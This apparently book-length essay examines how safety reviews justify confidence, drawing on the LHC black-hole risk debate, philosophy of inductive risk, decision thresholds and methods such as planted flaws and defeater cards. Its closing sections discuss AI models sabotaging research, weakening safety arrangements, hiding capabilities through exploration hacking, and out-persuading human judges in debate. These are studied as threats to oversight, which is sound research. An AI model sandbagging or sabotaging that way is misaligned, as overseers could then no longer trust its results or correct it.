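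1. Black holes should evaporate. Apart from Hawking's calculation, quantum theory implies that an object made from a pair of quarks can decay back into ordinary particles.
2. If they don't evaporate, most would start with an electric charge, because quarks have one. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. To escape this argument, black holes would have to lose their charge without evaporating, although physicists explain both processes by similar quantum principles.
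3. If stable, neutral black holes exist anyway, their growth depends on the distance at which gravity begins to behave in the ordinary way. If this is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun will last.
4. If the distance is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside white dwarfs, which are far denser than the Earth, and destroyed them. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

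The ranges in the last two stages overlap, so together they cover every distance. The white dwarfs must be heavy enough to stop a black hole, and their magnetic fields must be weak enough to let cosmic rays in at full energy. According to Johnson, the case depended on eight stars. Neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs, provide a further check.

The safety case for strangelets also rests on separate arguments. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays containing heavy nuclei have hit its surface directly for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. To apply this to colliders, physicists had to assume that collisions of iron nuclei resemble those of gold or lead, and to guess how fast the strangelets would move. Another argument is that strangelets produced when cosmic rays collided in space would have gathered in stars and made them explode. This requires no assumption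 about speed, but it assumes that strangelets last long enough for stars to form. Ellis and colleagues add that heavy-ion collisions are so hot that a strangelet would be about as likely to form in one as an ice cube in a furnace.

One of these arguments contained a flaw that reviewers had missed. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that if collisions destroyed most planets, everybody able to ask about it would still live on a planet that had survived. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Ord and colleagues note that by then the RHIC had been running for five years, relying on a report with this flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion was still reassuring. Distant white dwarfs mostly escape the problem, because we would exist whether or not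 they had survived.

### The critics

Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at Tübingen, calculated that a black hole might end the world a little over five years after the LHC reached full energy. Hermann Nicolai, a gravity specialist whom CERN asked to comment, found the argument invalid and internally inconsistent. American opponents sued to stop the machine, but the court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction and never considered the physics. The LHC has run at close to its full energy since 2015 without any sign of a black hole.

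*On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga 2008) raised a more technical challenge. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate normally and black holes that do not evaporate at all. Plaga proposed a case in between, in which radiation is very weak at first and grows as the black hole swallows matter. He calculated that one inside the Earth would settle at radiating about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, over a thousand times the heat that flows out of the planet. The same black hole in a white dwarf would be too faint to notice, so the survival of white dwarfs would not show that the Earth is safe.

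Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga had applied a formula outside the range where its assumed relation between a black hole's mass and radius holds. They put the correct power output at about a tenth of a microwatt, smaller than his figure by a factor of 10²³. If they are right, Plaga made a calculation error, which a physicist can check without deciding whether Hawking radiation exists. Plaga rejected the criticism in a revised version of his paper. He also objects that their calculation of how white dwarfs stop black holes applies only to black holes above a certain mass, and that lighter ones might pass through. Their short reply does not discuss this point.

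Whether or not Plaga is right about the physics, he looked for flaws in a good place, because assuming that an argument fails completely does not cover every way it might partly fail.

### Another argument or another reviewer

Suppose an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and any such flaw has a 1 in 5 chance of lying in a blind spot that all the available reviewers share. Even if a thousand reviewers removed every other flaw, a 1 in 5,000 chance would remain. Now suppose a second argument for the same conclusion has a 1 in 50 chance of being flawed for unrelated reasons, which makes it twenty times as likely to be flawed as the first. Without any review, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1 in 50,000, a tenth of the chance that remains after the thousand reviews.

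A second safety argument may protect people even if the first has a flaw that reviewers never find. If quantum theory is wrong about black holes and they don't evaporate, the evidence from white dwarfs remains, because it depends on astronomy and on how dense matter behaves.

The calculation holds only if the flaws are unrelated. If the second argument were flawed in a quarter of the cases where the first was, perhaps because both use the same theory of gravity, the chance that both are flawed would be 1 in 4,000, slightly higher than with the reviewers. Two arguments can also share flaws because the same people, with the same habits, produced them. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiments to take part in such debates.

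### Guessing the second part

The obvious objection to the formula is that nobody can supply the numbers it needs. To say how likely disaster is if current physics is wrong, we would need to know the correct physics, and we don't. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what this probability should be.

But anyone who leaves the number out and takes the experts' one in a billion as the actual risk is treating the second part of the formula as practically zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, adds that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

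Ord and colleagues also work backwards. Suppose people have decided that the risk from the LHC must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1 in 650. People who could not have estimated that chance may still be able to say whether they believe it is below 1 in 650.

They thought it would be bold to assume so without a substantial argument. This seems too pessimistic about black holes. If an argument fails, we are roughly where we were before we heard it, and few physicists would have put the chance of disaster as high as 1 in 650 to begin with. Disaster would require extra dimensions of a suitable size, black holes that do not evaporate, and some way for them to lose their charge. But this reasoning is also an argument that could be wrong, and it relies on some of the physics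 in question. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) describes the resulting regress, in which every estimate of an error has its own error and people have to use judgement to decide where to stop.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though any flaw in a safety argument might hide a catastrophe. They reason that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The LHC was different because physicists had published theories in which it would make black holes, and critics had described specifically what might happen next.

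They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and readers should take experts' figures at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance that they were right would raise an expert's estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

CERN's physicists never published a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. That figure might be right if his argument is sound, but nobody can be that sure of an argument. A useful estimate would also have included the chance that the white dwarf argument and the others were all flawed, and the chance of disaster if they were, with reasons that critics such as Plaga could challenge.

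## How catastrophic and irreversible harm changes the standard

Whether to go ahead depends on how severe and how reversible the harm would be, as well as how likely it is. Suppose reviewers are 98.9 per cent confident in two safety claims, as they were in the earlier example after a claim passed a review that catches nine in ten false claims. One claim is about the invented infusion pump. The other is about an invented bacterium that digests plastic waste, which its maker wants to release into the sea and says will not harm marine life. Each claim has about a 1 in 91 chance of being false. Hospitals can stop using a pump, but nobody can collect a bacterium that has spread through an ocean, so most people would want better evidence before releasing it.

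### How serious a mistake would be

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) extended this point to science in general in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses although no evidence ever completely verifies one, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anybody had consciously asked the question in that form.

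*Reasons* (2002), a paper on argumentation theory, extends the point to all arguments, because how strong our grounds must be depends on what we are reasoning for. Siegel and Biro require adequate reasons, so we still need to know how strong reasons must be to count as adequate.

*Inductive risk*, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, explains that Hempel saw a rule for accepting hypotheses as a kind of decision rule. Judging such a rule requires first deciding how good or bad each of the four outcomes in the earlier table about the pump would be. But Hempel did not count values as evidence for a hypothesis. For example, how much we would hate to lose the fish has no bearing on whether the bacterium kills them.

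Jeffrey (1956) objected that scientists, as scientists, do not accept or reject hypotheses but only assign them probabilities, and other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 98.9 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98.9 per cent, which takes the same kind of decision. Rudner was right that assessors must decide when a figure is good enough to report. But a regulator can apply its own view of the stakes to a reported figure, which it cannot do if the assessor reports only that the risk is acceptable.

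### Borderline tumours

Douglas's better answer to Jeffrey is that scientists make such decisions long before they report a probability. Her example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they dosed rats for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers for the study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree, so they voted.

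Counting every borderline growth as harmless may make dioxin look safer than it is and harm the public, while counting them all as cancer may make it look more dangerous than it is and lead industry to pay for needless controls. Maine relaxed its dioxin limit after the 1990 count. Researchers often guard against such bias by hiding from pathologists which animals received the chemical. That could not fully work here, because at the two higher doses the pathologists could see other signs of poisoning in the liver.

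The study could also miss a small increase in cancer because it had only 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would contain no extra cancers about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

Testing the bacterium involves similar choices. If the fish in one tank die, the testers have to decide whether to blame the bacterium or a broken heater, and the regulator may see only the final count. Douglas concludes that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error themselves, because the people who make the public decision never see these choices. She is right that the choices are unavoidable, but if the testers lean towards caution and the regulator then demands extra confidence because the stakes are high, nobody can tell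 how much caution went into the decision. The testers could at least report the result with and without the doubtful tank.

### Licensing without believing

A regulator can grant a licence without believing the safety claim. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose system for grading scientific theories was later adapted by safety engineers, distinguished belief, which is involuntary, from acceptance, which is a policy that people choose. Frankish (2004), in *The premising machine*, quotes his definition of acceptance as a policy of including a proposition "among one's premisses for deciding what to do or think" in a particular context. Cohen's "acceptance" is not the outcome of a review, so "working premise" is a clearer name for it. He asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept. A juror who feels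 sure of a defendant's guilt only because of a rumour can still vote to acquit.

Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) argues that it can be reasonable to take something as a premise in one context and not in another. In one of his examples, quoted in Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, someone planning building work assumes that every contractor will charge the top of the estimated range, to check that there is enough money. The same person would reason differently if offered a bet on the total cost.

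During an epidemic, a regulator might license a hastily designed ventilator because patients would die without one, even though it thinks the ventilator is only 40 per cent likely to meet its claimed failure rate and so does not believe the claim. The regulator might also be 99 per cent confident that a bacterium is harmless, sincerely say that it believes so, and still refuse to allow its release because a mistake could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm.

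Paglieri objects that we can explain such cases without a second attitude. The builder is cautious because they think the highest price is unlikely but possible, and they badly want to avoid running out of money. The regulator's decisions also follow from how likely it thinks the claim is and what it wants to prevent. Working premises are still useful to institutions, because nurses can follow a rule such as "treat this pump as safe for adults on a ward" without estimating anything. But someone may mistake the premise for a finding and send the pump home with a child.

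A similar issue has come up in research on self-deception. According to one theory, people need more evidence to believe something when an error would have worse consequences for them. Lynch argues in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* that the theory probably describes acceptance instead of belief.

### Whether stakes change what people know

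Other philosophers think the stakes affect knowledge itself. According to *pragmatic encroachment*, whether you know something depends partly on your practical situation, not only on your evidence and whether the thing is true. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) gives the example of someone who would ordinarily say they know that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, but might think they no longer know it on a game show with $1 million at stake.

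Fantl and McGrath (2014), in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, start from a story by the Victorian mathematician William Clifford. A shipowner stifles his doubts about an old ship, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Fantl and McGrath compare him with a museum visitor who reads on a placard that an old ship is still seaworthy, and walks on. They think that the visitor knows that the ship is seaworthy. A shipowner with no better evidence than the placard could not justifiably send hundreds of people to sea in it. They argue as follows:

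1. If you know that the ship is seaworthy, that is a reason for you to believe some other things, such as that it will return safely from a modest voyage.
2. If it is a reason to believe those things, it is also a reason to believe that an inspection would be a waste of money.
3. If it is a reason to believe that, it is a reason to skip the inspection.
4. If the fact is well enough supported to be a reason for doing something, it is well enough supported to justify doing it.

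So anyone who knows that the ship is seaworthy may skip the inspection. The shipowner must not skip it, so he does not know that the ship is seaworthy, although the visitor with the same evidence does know. Fantl and McGrath defend the fourth step by pointing out that it would sound absurd to weigh the fact that the ship is seaworthy against the serious risk that it isn't.

Defenders of this view state it in different ways. Fantl and McGrath say that Jason Stanley emphasises the stakes, whereas they have argued that you know something only if the gap between your evidence and perfect evidence makes no difference to what you should do. A passenger's life is at stake in mid-ocean, but better evidence would not change what the passenger should do, so the two versions seem to disagree about whether the passenger can know that the ship is seaworthy.

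Baron Reed, who debates Fantl and McGrath in the same volume, thinks that the stakes affect only what people should do. He imagines an experiment in which he gets a jelly bean for correctly saying when Julius Caesar was born and a horrible electric shock for a wrong answer. He remembers that it was 100 BC, sensibly says nothing, and still tells himself that he knows. He then adds a second game with the same question, but with $1,000 for a right answer and a slap on the wrist for a wrong one. It would be rational to answer in the second game but not in the first, so on the rival view he would both know and not know the date at the same time. An assessor would be in the same position with a valve that one customer uses in a garden sprinkler and another in an infusion pump.

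Reed proposes that knowledge comes in degrees, that evidence fixes the degree, and that a person with more at stake needs a higher degree before acting. He agrees that nobody weighs a fact against the risk that it is false. His explanation is that once people worry that something is false, they stop treating it as a reason and may reason from its probability instead.

Both sides would tell the shipowner to have the ship inspected. Reed's account suits safety reviews better, because a report that gives a probability and the grounds for it is useful to readers with different amounts at stake. But Fantl and McGrath have a point about how people talk. If an assessor writes that a system is "known to be safe", many readers will take that as permission to use it, including some with far more to lose than the assessor had in mind.

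### A break-even chance

If the stakes determine how much evidence is enough for action, it should be possible to say how much. Let *q* be the chance that the safety claim is false. Deployment gains *B* if the claim is true and loses *L* if it is false, and refusing leaves everything as it was. On average, deployment is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*. This is more than nothing only if

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

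If *L* is a thousand times *B*, the chance that the claim is false must be below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A review that leaves people 98.9 per cent confident is good enough only if *L* is less than 90 times *B*. The table also shows how good a review must be to reach each threshold if people were 90 per cent confident beforehand.

| Loss compared with gain | Chance of a false claim must be below | Detection probability needed |
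|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 11 | 0.1 |
| 90 times | 1 in 91 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 1,001 | 0.991 |
| 1,000,000 times | about 1 in a million | 0.999991 |

For the last row, reviewers would have to miss no more than nine false claims in a million. Nobody could show that a panel was that good, so most of the confidence would have to come from evidence that existed before the review.

*L* is the average loss if the claim is false, which may be much smaller than the worst possible loss. If a harmful bacterium had a 1 in 50 chance of destroying the world's fisheries and would otherwise do little damage, *L* would be about a fiftieth of the value of the fisheries. Ord and colleagues showed that *q* has to include the chance that the safety argument is itself mistaken.

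The result also depends on whose gains and losses people count. Suppose Clifford's shipowner saves 1 by skipping repairs if the ship survives, and has a net loss of 2 if it sinks, because it is insured. Counting only his own money, he should sail unless the chance of sinking is above 1 in 3. If counting the emigrants' lives raises the loss to 1,000, the limit falls to 1 in 1,001. A company that keeps the gains from a system while other people bear most of the losses has the same reason to be satisfied with weak evidence, even if it reports that evidence honestly.

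### Waiting for a test

The threshold compares deploying now with never deploying, but people can often wait and learn more. Suppose releasing the bacterium gains 10 if it is harmless and loses 1,000 if it isn't, and the safety claim has a 0.5 per cent chance of being false. That is below the threshold of 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent, so the release passes. Its expected value is 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95.

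The maker could instead spend a year testing the bacterium in sealed tanks of seawater. The delay would cut the gain to 8, because more plastic would build up in the meantime, but the test would catch 80 per cent of flaws, and the maker would cancel the release if it found one. The expected value of waiting is 0.995 × 8 − 0.005 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 6.96. Waiting is the better choice, even though immediate release also has a positive expected value.

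| Cost of a disaster | Release now | Wait for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.95 | 6.96 |
| 100 | 9.45 | 7.86 |

If a disaster would cost only 100, releasing now is better. The two choices are equal when a disaster costs about 500.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and people will learn more about its costs and benefits later. They showed that comparing average gains and losses as if nobody would learn anything makes development look better than it is. This is true even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk, because developing now gives up the chance to use what people learn later. They called the value of keeping that chance *quasi-option value*.

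If people could reverse the release, they could learn from it directly. Suppose the maker could kill off the bacterium after only 5 per cent of the damage. The loss would then be 50, releasing now would be worth 9.7, and waiting would be worth 7.91. So a large harm that builds up slowly in a system people can switch off justifies much less delay than an equally large harm nobody can stop.

Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it. If the tanks could not reproduce the conditions that make the bacterium dangerous, the test would catch nothing, and waiting would be worth 2.96, less than the 4.95 from releasing now. With these numbers, the test has to catch about 40 per cent of flaws before waiting becomes better than releasing now. People who complain that a regulator is merely postponing a decision are therefore sometimes right, and they can fairly ask what the regulator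 expects to learn.

### No second review

Several defences of critical review, including Mill's standing invitation and Botting's appeal to repeated discussion, rely on people correcting mistakes later. This can work for an infusion pump, because after a death the pump can be recalled and the next panel can learn what to ask. If the harm is irreversible, people might later establish that the reviewers were wrong, but they could not repair the damage, and a severe enough harm might leave nobody to discuss it.

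A regulator of such systems also cannot learn how good its reviews are by waiting for failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one accepted claim in a thousand ends in disaster, it would need about 3,000 deployments without a disaster. If the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, the chance of at least one disaster in 3,000 deployments would be about 95 per cent. So if its reviews were not good enough, the regulator would probably find out only after a disaster they were meant to prevent.

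### What refusing costs

The simple threshold leaves out the harm done by refusing, and refusing usually does some. Douglas counts the cost of needless regulation as well as the harm to public health from too little, and says it is not plausible to value one and ignore the other. If refusing does harm *C*, deployment is better when *q* is below (*B* + *C*)/(*B* + *L*). Suppose the bacterium would bring a benefit of 1 and could cause a loss of 1,000, and the plastic left in the sea would do damage worth 9. The limit on *q* then rises from about 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent.

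Refusal can also do permanent harm, for instance if plastic kills off a species while the tests continue. In the two-period example, if the year of waiting carried a 0.5 per cent chance of a permanent loss of 1,000, the value of waiting would fall by 5 to 1.96, and releasing now would be better. Irreversibility is a reason to delay only to the extent that the new system is more likely to cause permanent harm than leaving things as they are.

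Some people respond to catastrophic risks by demanding certainty. Fantl and McGrath reject a similar demand about knowledge. They say that if knowing something required enough evidence to act on it in every imaginable situation, nobody would know anything, because there is almost always some imaginable situation with high enough stakes. A safety standard becomes similarly impossible to meet if it treats a disaster as infinitely bad, because the acceptable probability of disaster falls to zero and no amount of evidence justifies the release. But refusing the release might also lead to an infinitely bad outcome by some unlikely route, so the standard forbids refusal too and gives no guidance.

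### Very small chances of very large losses

The arithmetic becomes unreliable when the loss is enormous and its chance is tiny. Suppose the loss is a million times the gain, *B*. If the chance that the safety claim is false is 1 in 10 million, the expected value of deployment is about 0.9*B*. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected value is about −9*B*. No review of documents could distinguish these two chances, and experts equally sure of the claim might give either one.

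A critic could also overturn almost any decision by describing a worse disaster. If the possible loss grew to a billion times the gain while the chance stayed at 1 in 10 million, the value would fall from 0.9*B* to about −99*B*, even though nobody had found any evidence against the system. One response is to ignore chances below a limit such as 1 in a million. That seems reasonable for a single decision, but if 10,000 companies each took an independent risk of that size, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 per cent.

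The threshold is much more useful when all the estimates of *q* fall on one side of it. If the loss is a thousand times the gain and the estimates run from 0.5 to 5 per cent, a regulator choosing only between deployment and refusal should refuse, whichever estimate is right. If they run from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the formula does not settle the matter, and the regulator has more reason to ask whether people could undo the deployment and whether an affordable test would narrow the range.

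## Ways to make acceptance better evidence of safety

A better search raises the detection probability, *d*, which makes acceptance stronger evidence of safety. Learning more about the size of *d* also helps, because uncertainty about *d* lowers the belief that acceptance justifies. Evidence from outside the discussion, such as thousands of uses without a failure, supports the claim regardless of what the reviewers said. Limiting a release reduces the loss if the claim is false, so the release can be justified with less belief in the claim.

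### Searching before reading

Reviewers who start with the maker's hazard log tend to concentrate on the hazards it lists. Suppose the log omits one fatal hazard. A reviewer might have a 40 per cent chance of thinking of it before reading the log, but only a 15 per cent chance after reading sixty well-argued entries about other hazards. The chance that at least one of three reviewers working separately would catch it is then 78 per cent if they look for hazards before reading the log, and 39 per cent if they read the log first. If *p*, the probability before the review that the claim is true, is 0.9, the probability after acceptance is 97.7 per cent in the first case and 93.6 per cent in the second.

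*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers do their own risk analysis before reading the developer's safety case. The review team's own analysis shows what reviewers can gain from doing one. The team described "precursor pathways", in which a current model weakens the developer's safety arrangements, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. But the team had already read DeepMind's case, so its experience does not test whether the order matters.

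Separate lists also make capture-recapture possible, since the overlap between two searches means little if one team has copied the other's headings. But outsiders usually know the system less well than its maker does, and starting from a blank sheet does not help reviewers whose training leads them to miss the same things.

### Planting flaws in a safety case

Airport security systems sometimes show screeners an X-ray image of a weapon that isn't in the bag, to test whether they would notice a real one. A regulator could test a review panel in a similar way. Someone outside the panel would put ten flaws into the pump's safety case, keep a sealed list of them, and count how many the panel reported. If the panel found seven, its detection rate for such flaws would be about 70 per cent.

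With only ten planted flaws, the panel's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. If *p* is 0.9, people would be between 93.3 and 99.2 per cent confident after acceptance. That range is wide, but most panels have not measured their detection rate.

The share of planted flaws the panel found also gives a rough estimate of how many genuine flaws it missed. If the panel found seven of ten planted flaws and 14 genuine ones, and genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the safety case probably contained about 20 genuine flaws, of which the panel missed about six.

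A panel's overall detection rate can hide its weakness at finding one kind of flaw. Suppose the panel found all six planted engineering flaws but only one of the four concerning life on a ward. Its overall rate would be 70 per cent, but if three-quarters of the flaws that kill patients arise on wards, its rate for fatal flaws would be about 44 per cent. The breakdown would be more useful to the regulator than the overall rate because it shows whom to add to the panel.

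People who plant flaws to test reviewers are limited by their own imagination. Copying flaws that real reviewers once missed, such as the mistake about the hot duct in the Nimrod safety case, would partly solve this. Reviewers may recognise famous examples, so less famous ones would be better.

Planting a false sentence in a document also tests only how well reviewers read. To test whether they would visit a ward, or open up a pump and compare it with the drawings, the regulator would have to plant the flaw in the pump itself and make certain to remove it afterwards.

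### Recording what nobody examined

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators end a review with a "sentencing statement", which gives their verdict and their reasons for trusting it. The suggested headings cover whether they understand the decision and the system, whether they can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, and whether the evidence is sufficient. Evaluators also say they explored doubts, dealt with biases and fallacies, and identified evidence that could disprove the case. They may conclude that the case is too weak to support any judgement.

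The heading about disproof is the most useful, because a reader can check whether anybody looked for the evidence that it names. But none of the headings asks what the evaluators left unexamined. The assessor who never asked whether nurses override alarms could have filled in most of them honestly. A short table would expose the gap:

| Question about the pump | Who looked, and how | What nobody examined |
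|---|---|---|
| Does the alarm sound? | Two engineers, with 400 test doses | Doses entered during a battery change |
| Do nurses obey it? | Nobody | Ward records, or nurses' own accounts |
| Is the drug library right? | A pharmacist, who read the table | Updates over the hospital network |

This table helps a later reader estimate *d* more accurately, although it does not improve the search already done. A reader who sees "Nobody" in the second row may decide to call a nurse. The table can list only omissions that the evaluators know about, and evaluators who fear blame have a reason to leave the last column short.

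Defeater cards record each objection in similar detail. *Defeater Cards* derives 16 criteria for the cards from 46 papers and groups them under who, what, when, where, why and how. In one of its examples, the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. A card gives the objection, the reply, the version of the system and the circumstances that should reopen the question.

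Reviewers need this information most when a system changes. Suppose the pump's maker answered an objection about battery swaps by describing how version 2 of the software restarts. If version 3 restarts differently, reviewers can see from the card that the old answer no longer applies. Hawkins also wants developers to keep the history of challenges and replies, but not in the main diagram, where it would obscure the argument about risk. The cards have been tried in two case studies, and studies with users are still to come. The case studies suggest that people can fill the cards in, but don't show whether reviewers who use them find more flaws.

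A complete record is of little use if the person who signs the decision does not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a good safety case no longer proves its authors understand the system. Schedules are short, and AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent without anyone having thought them through.

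One proposed remedy is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make a particular decision. The statement covers the system in its setting, the argument that the system is safe, the decision, and why the decision is framed as it is. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. They treat any unease as a clue to a possible defeater.

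The team tried the method on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its robots. This led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the paperwork. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

Tests like these could improve two of the five steps in detecting a fault: recognising what evidence means and rejecting a weak answer. Prediction is probably the hardest to fake. An assessor could ask the head of a pump programme what the pump does if the battery fails while a nurse is typing, then take out the battery to check the answer. The tests would do less where the accepted theory is wrong. Lord Kelvin, for example, could have explained, applied and defended his mistaken account of the cooling Earth better than almost anyone.

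### Challenges written by AI

Language models can produce objections far faster than people. *Defeater Cards* mentions earlier research that used such models to look for defeaters, and Bloomfield and Rushby are exploring ways to generate useful classes of defeaters, perhaps automatically.

The speed would help most with combinations of hazards. The earlier hazard log with 60 entries had 34,220 groups of three, which people would need more than 2,800 hours to discuss. A model could go through them all and pass on the most worrying one per cent. At 15 minutes each, reviewers could consider those 342 groups in about 86 hours. The gain depends on the model choosing the right groups. The model also could not pair a listed hazard with one that nobody had listed.

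AI challengers may also be good at identifying problems that are known elsewhere, if somebody has written them down. Nurses and researchers have published a great deal about staff who ignore alarms, so a model might well have produced the question that the maker and the assessor missed. It would be much less likely to identify a habit on one ward that nobody had described.

Large numbers of objections have drawbacks too. Hawkins tells developers to concentrate on challenges that could threaten the case instead of collecting trivial ones. AI makes it easier to pad a case with weak objections, and reviewers who have dismissed 300 false alarms may then dismiss a real problem. If the model that raises the objections also helped to write the safety case, it may miss flaws that it introduced.

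Counting how many planted flaws an AI challenger finds would test it better than counting its objections. Demonstrating a very high detection rate takes thousands of planted flaws, more than any human panel would put up with, but a model could work through them quickly. The result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones and to the version of the model tested.

### Two AI systems in a debate

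Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 training two AI systems through *debate*. The systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The debaters can narrow a large question to one small disputed point, so the judge may be able to settle a matter too complicated to judge as a whole.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. The improvement had not appeared when the debaters had little or no such advantage.

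Experiments with human debaters also revealed a problem called *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose one debater claims that the pump's software can never exceed the dose limit, and supports this with 1,000 small steps, one of which is false. Finding the false step would take more computing than either side could ever do. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong, but has to identify the false step, and a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge sees an argument in which every step the opponent can examine holds up.

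The challenger then has almost no chance of detecting the flaw, even though it is in the text and the challenger is as capable as the proponent. More time and more challengers hardly help.

In *prover-estimator debate*, the challenger no longer has to locate the flaw. The prover divides the claim into smaller ones, and the challenger, called the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover has to show that some of these probabilities are wrong. An argument might have 100 steps, one of them false, with neither side able to tell which. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which is too low to support the conclusion. The prover cannot show that any particular estimate is too low, because she cannot tell the false step from the others.

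*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a proof based on computational indistinguishability, a concept from cryptography. Two things are computationally indistinguishable if nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell them apart.

According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol works only if small changes in the probabilities of the steps make little difference to the conclusion. Otherwise it gives no answer. A safety argument that depends on controlling every one of sixty hazards seems to fail this condition. If each hazard is 99.9 per cent likely to be under control, the whole argument holds with probability 94 per cent, but if each is 99 per cent likely, that falls to 55 per cent. Getting no answer is much better than a false acceptance, but it will frustrate a company that wants to deploy a system.

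The sketch by Buhl and colleagues imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the agent so good at the debate game that neither side could do much better by playing differently.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known fraction of cases.
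3. Continued training keeps the fraction small while the agent is in use.
4. That many errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the model holds back. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids trying moves that training would reward, such as a good counterargument it does not want people to know about. Someone reading the debates would find no trace of it. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting exploration hacking, but say nobody yet knows how to do so reliably. They do not think a developer could currently make a strong case from their sketch.

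### Whether the winner is right

Debate also relies on judges who reward correct answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuade people. In their first study, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had picked the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

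AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI did no better than the coached debaters once the researchers held it to human length and speed. In the first study, it had written an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

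The results show that one side can win just because it has more to say and says it faster. They do not show that AI systems persuade people of falsehoods more easily than of truths, because the researchers measured whether people changed their minds, and a policy proposal is seldom simply true or false.

This could make a safety review worse. In the earlier example, reviewers rejected weak answers 60 per cent of the time, which gave a detection probability *d* of 48 per cent. If an AI acting as proponent could answer within seconds, at length and with many facts, reviewers might reject its weak answers only 40 per cent of the time. Then *d* would drop to 32 per cent, even though the replies on record would be more thorough than before.

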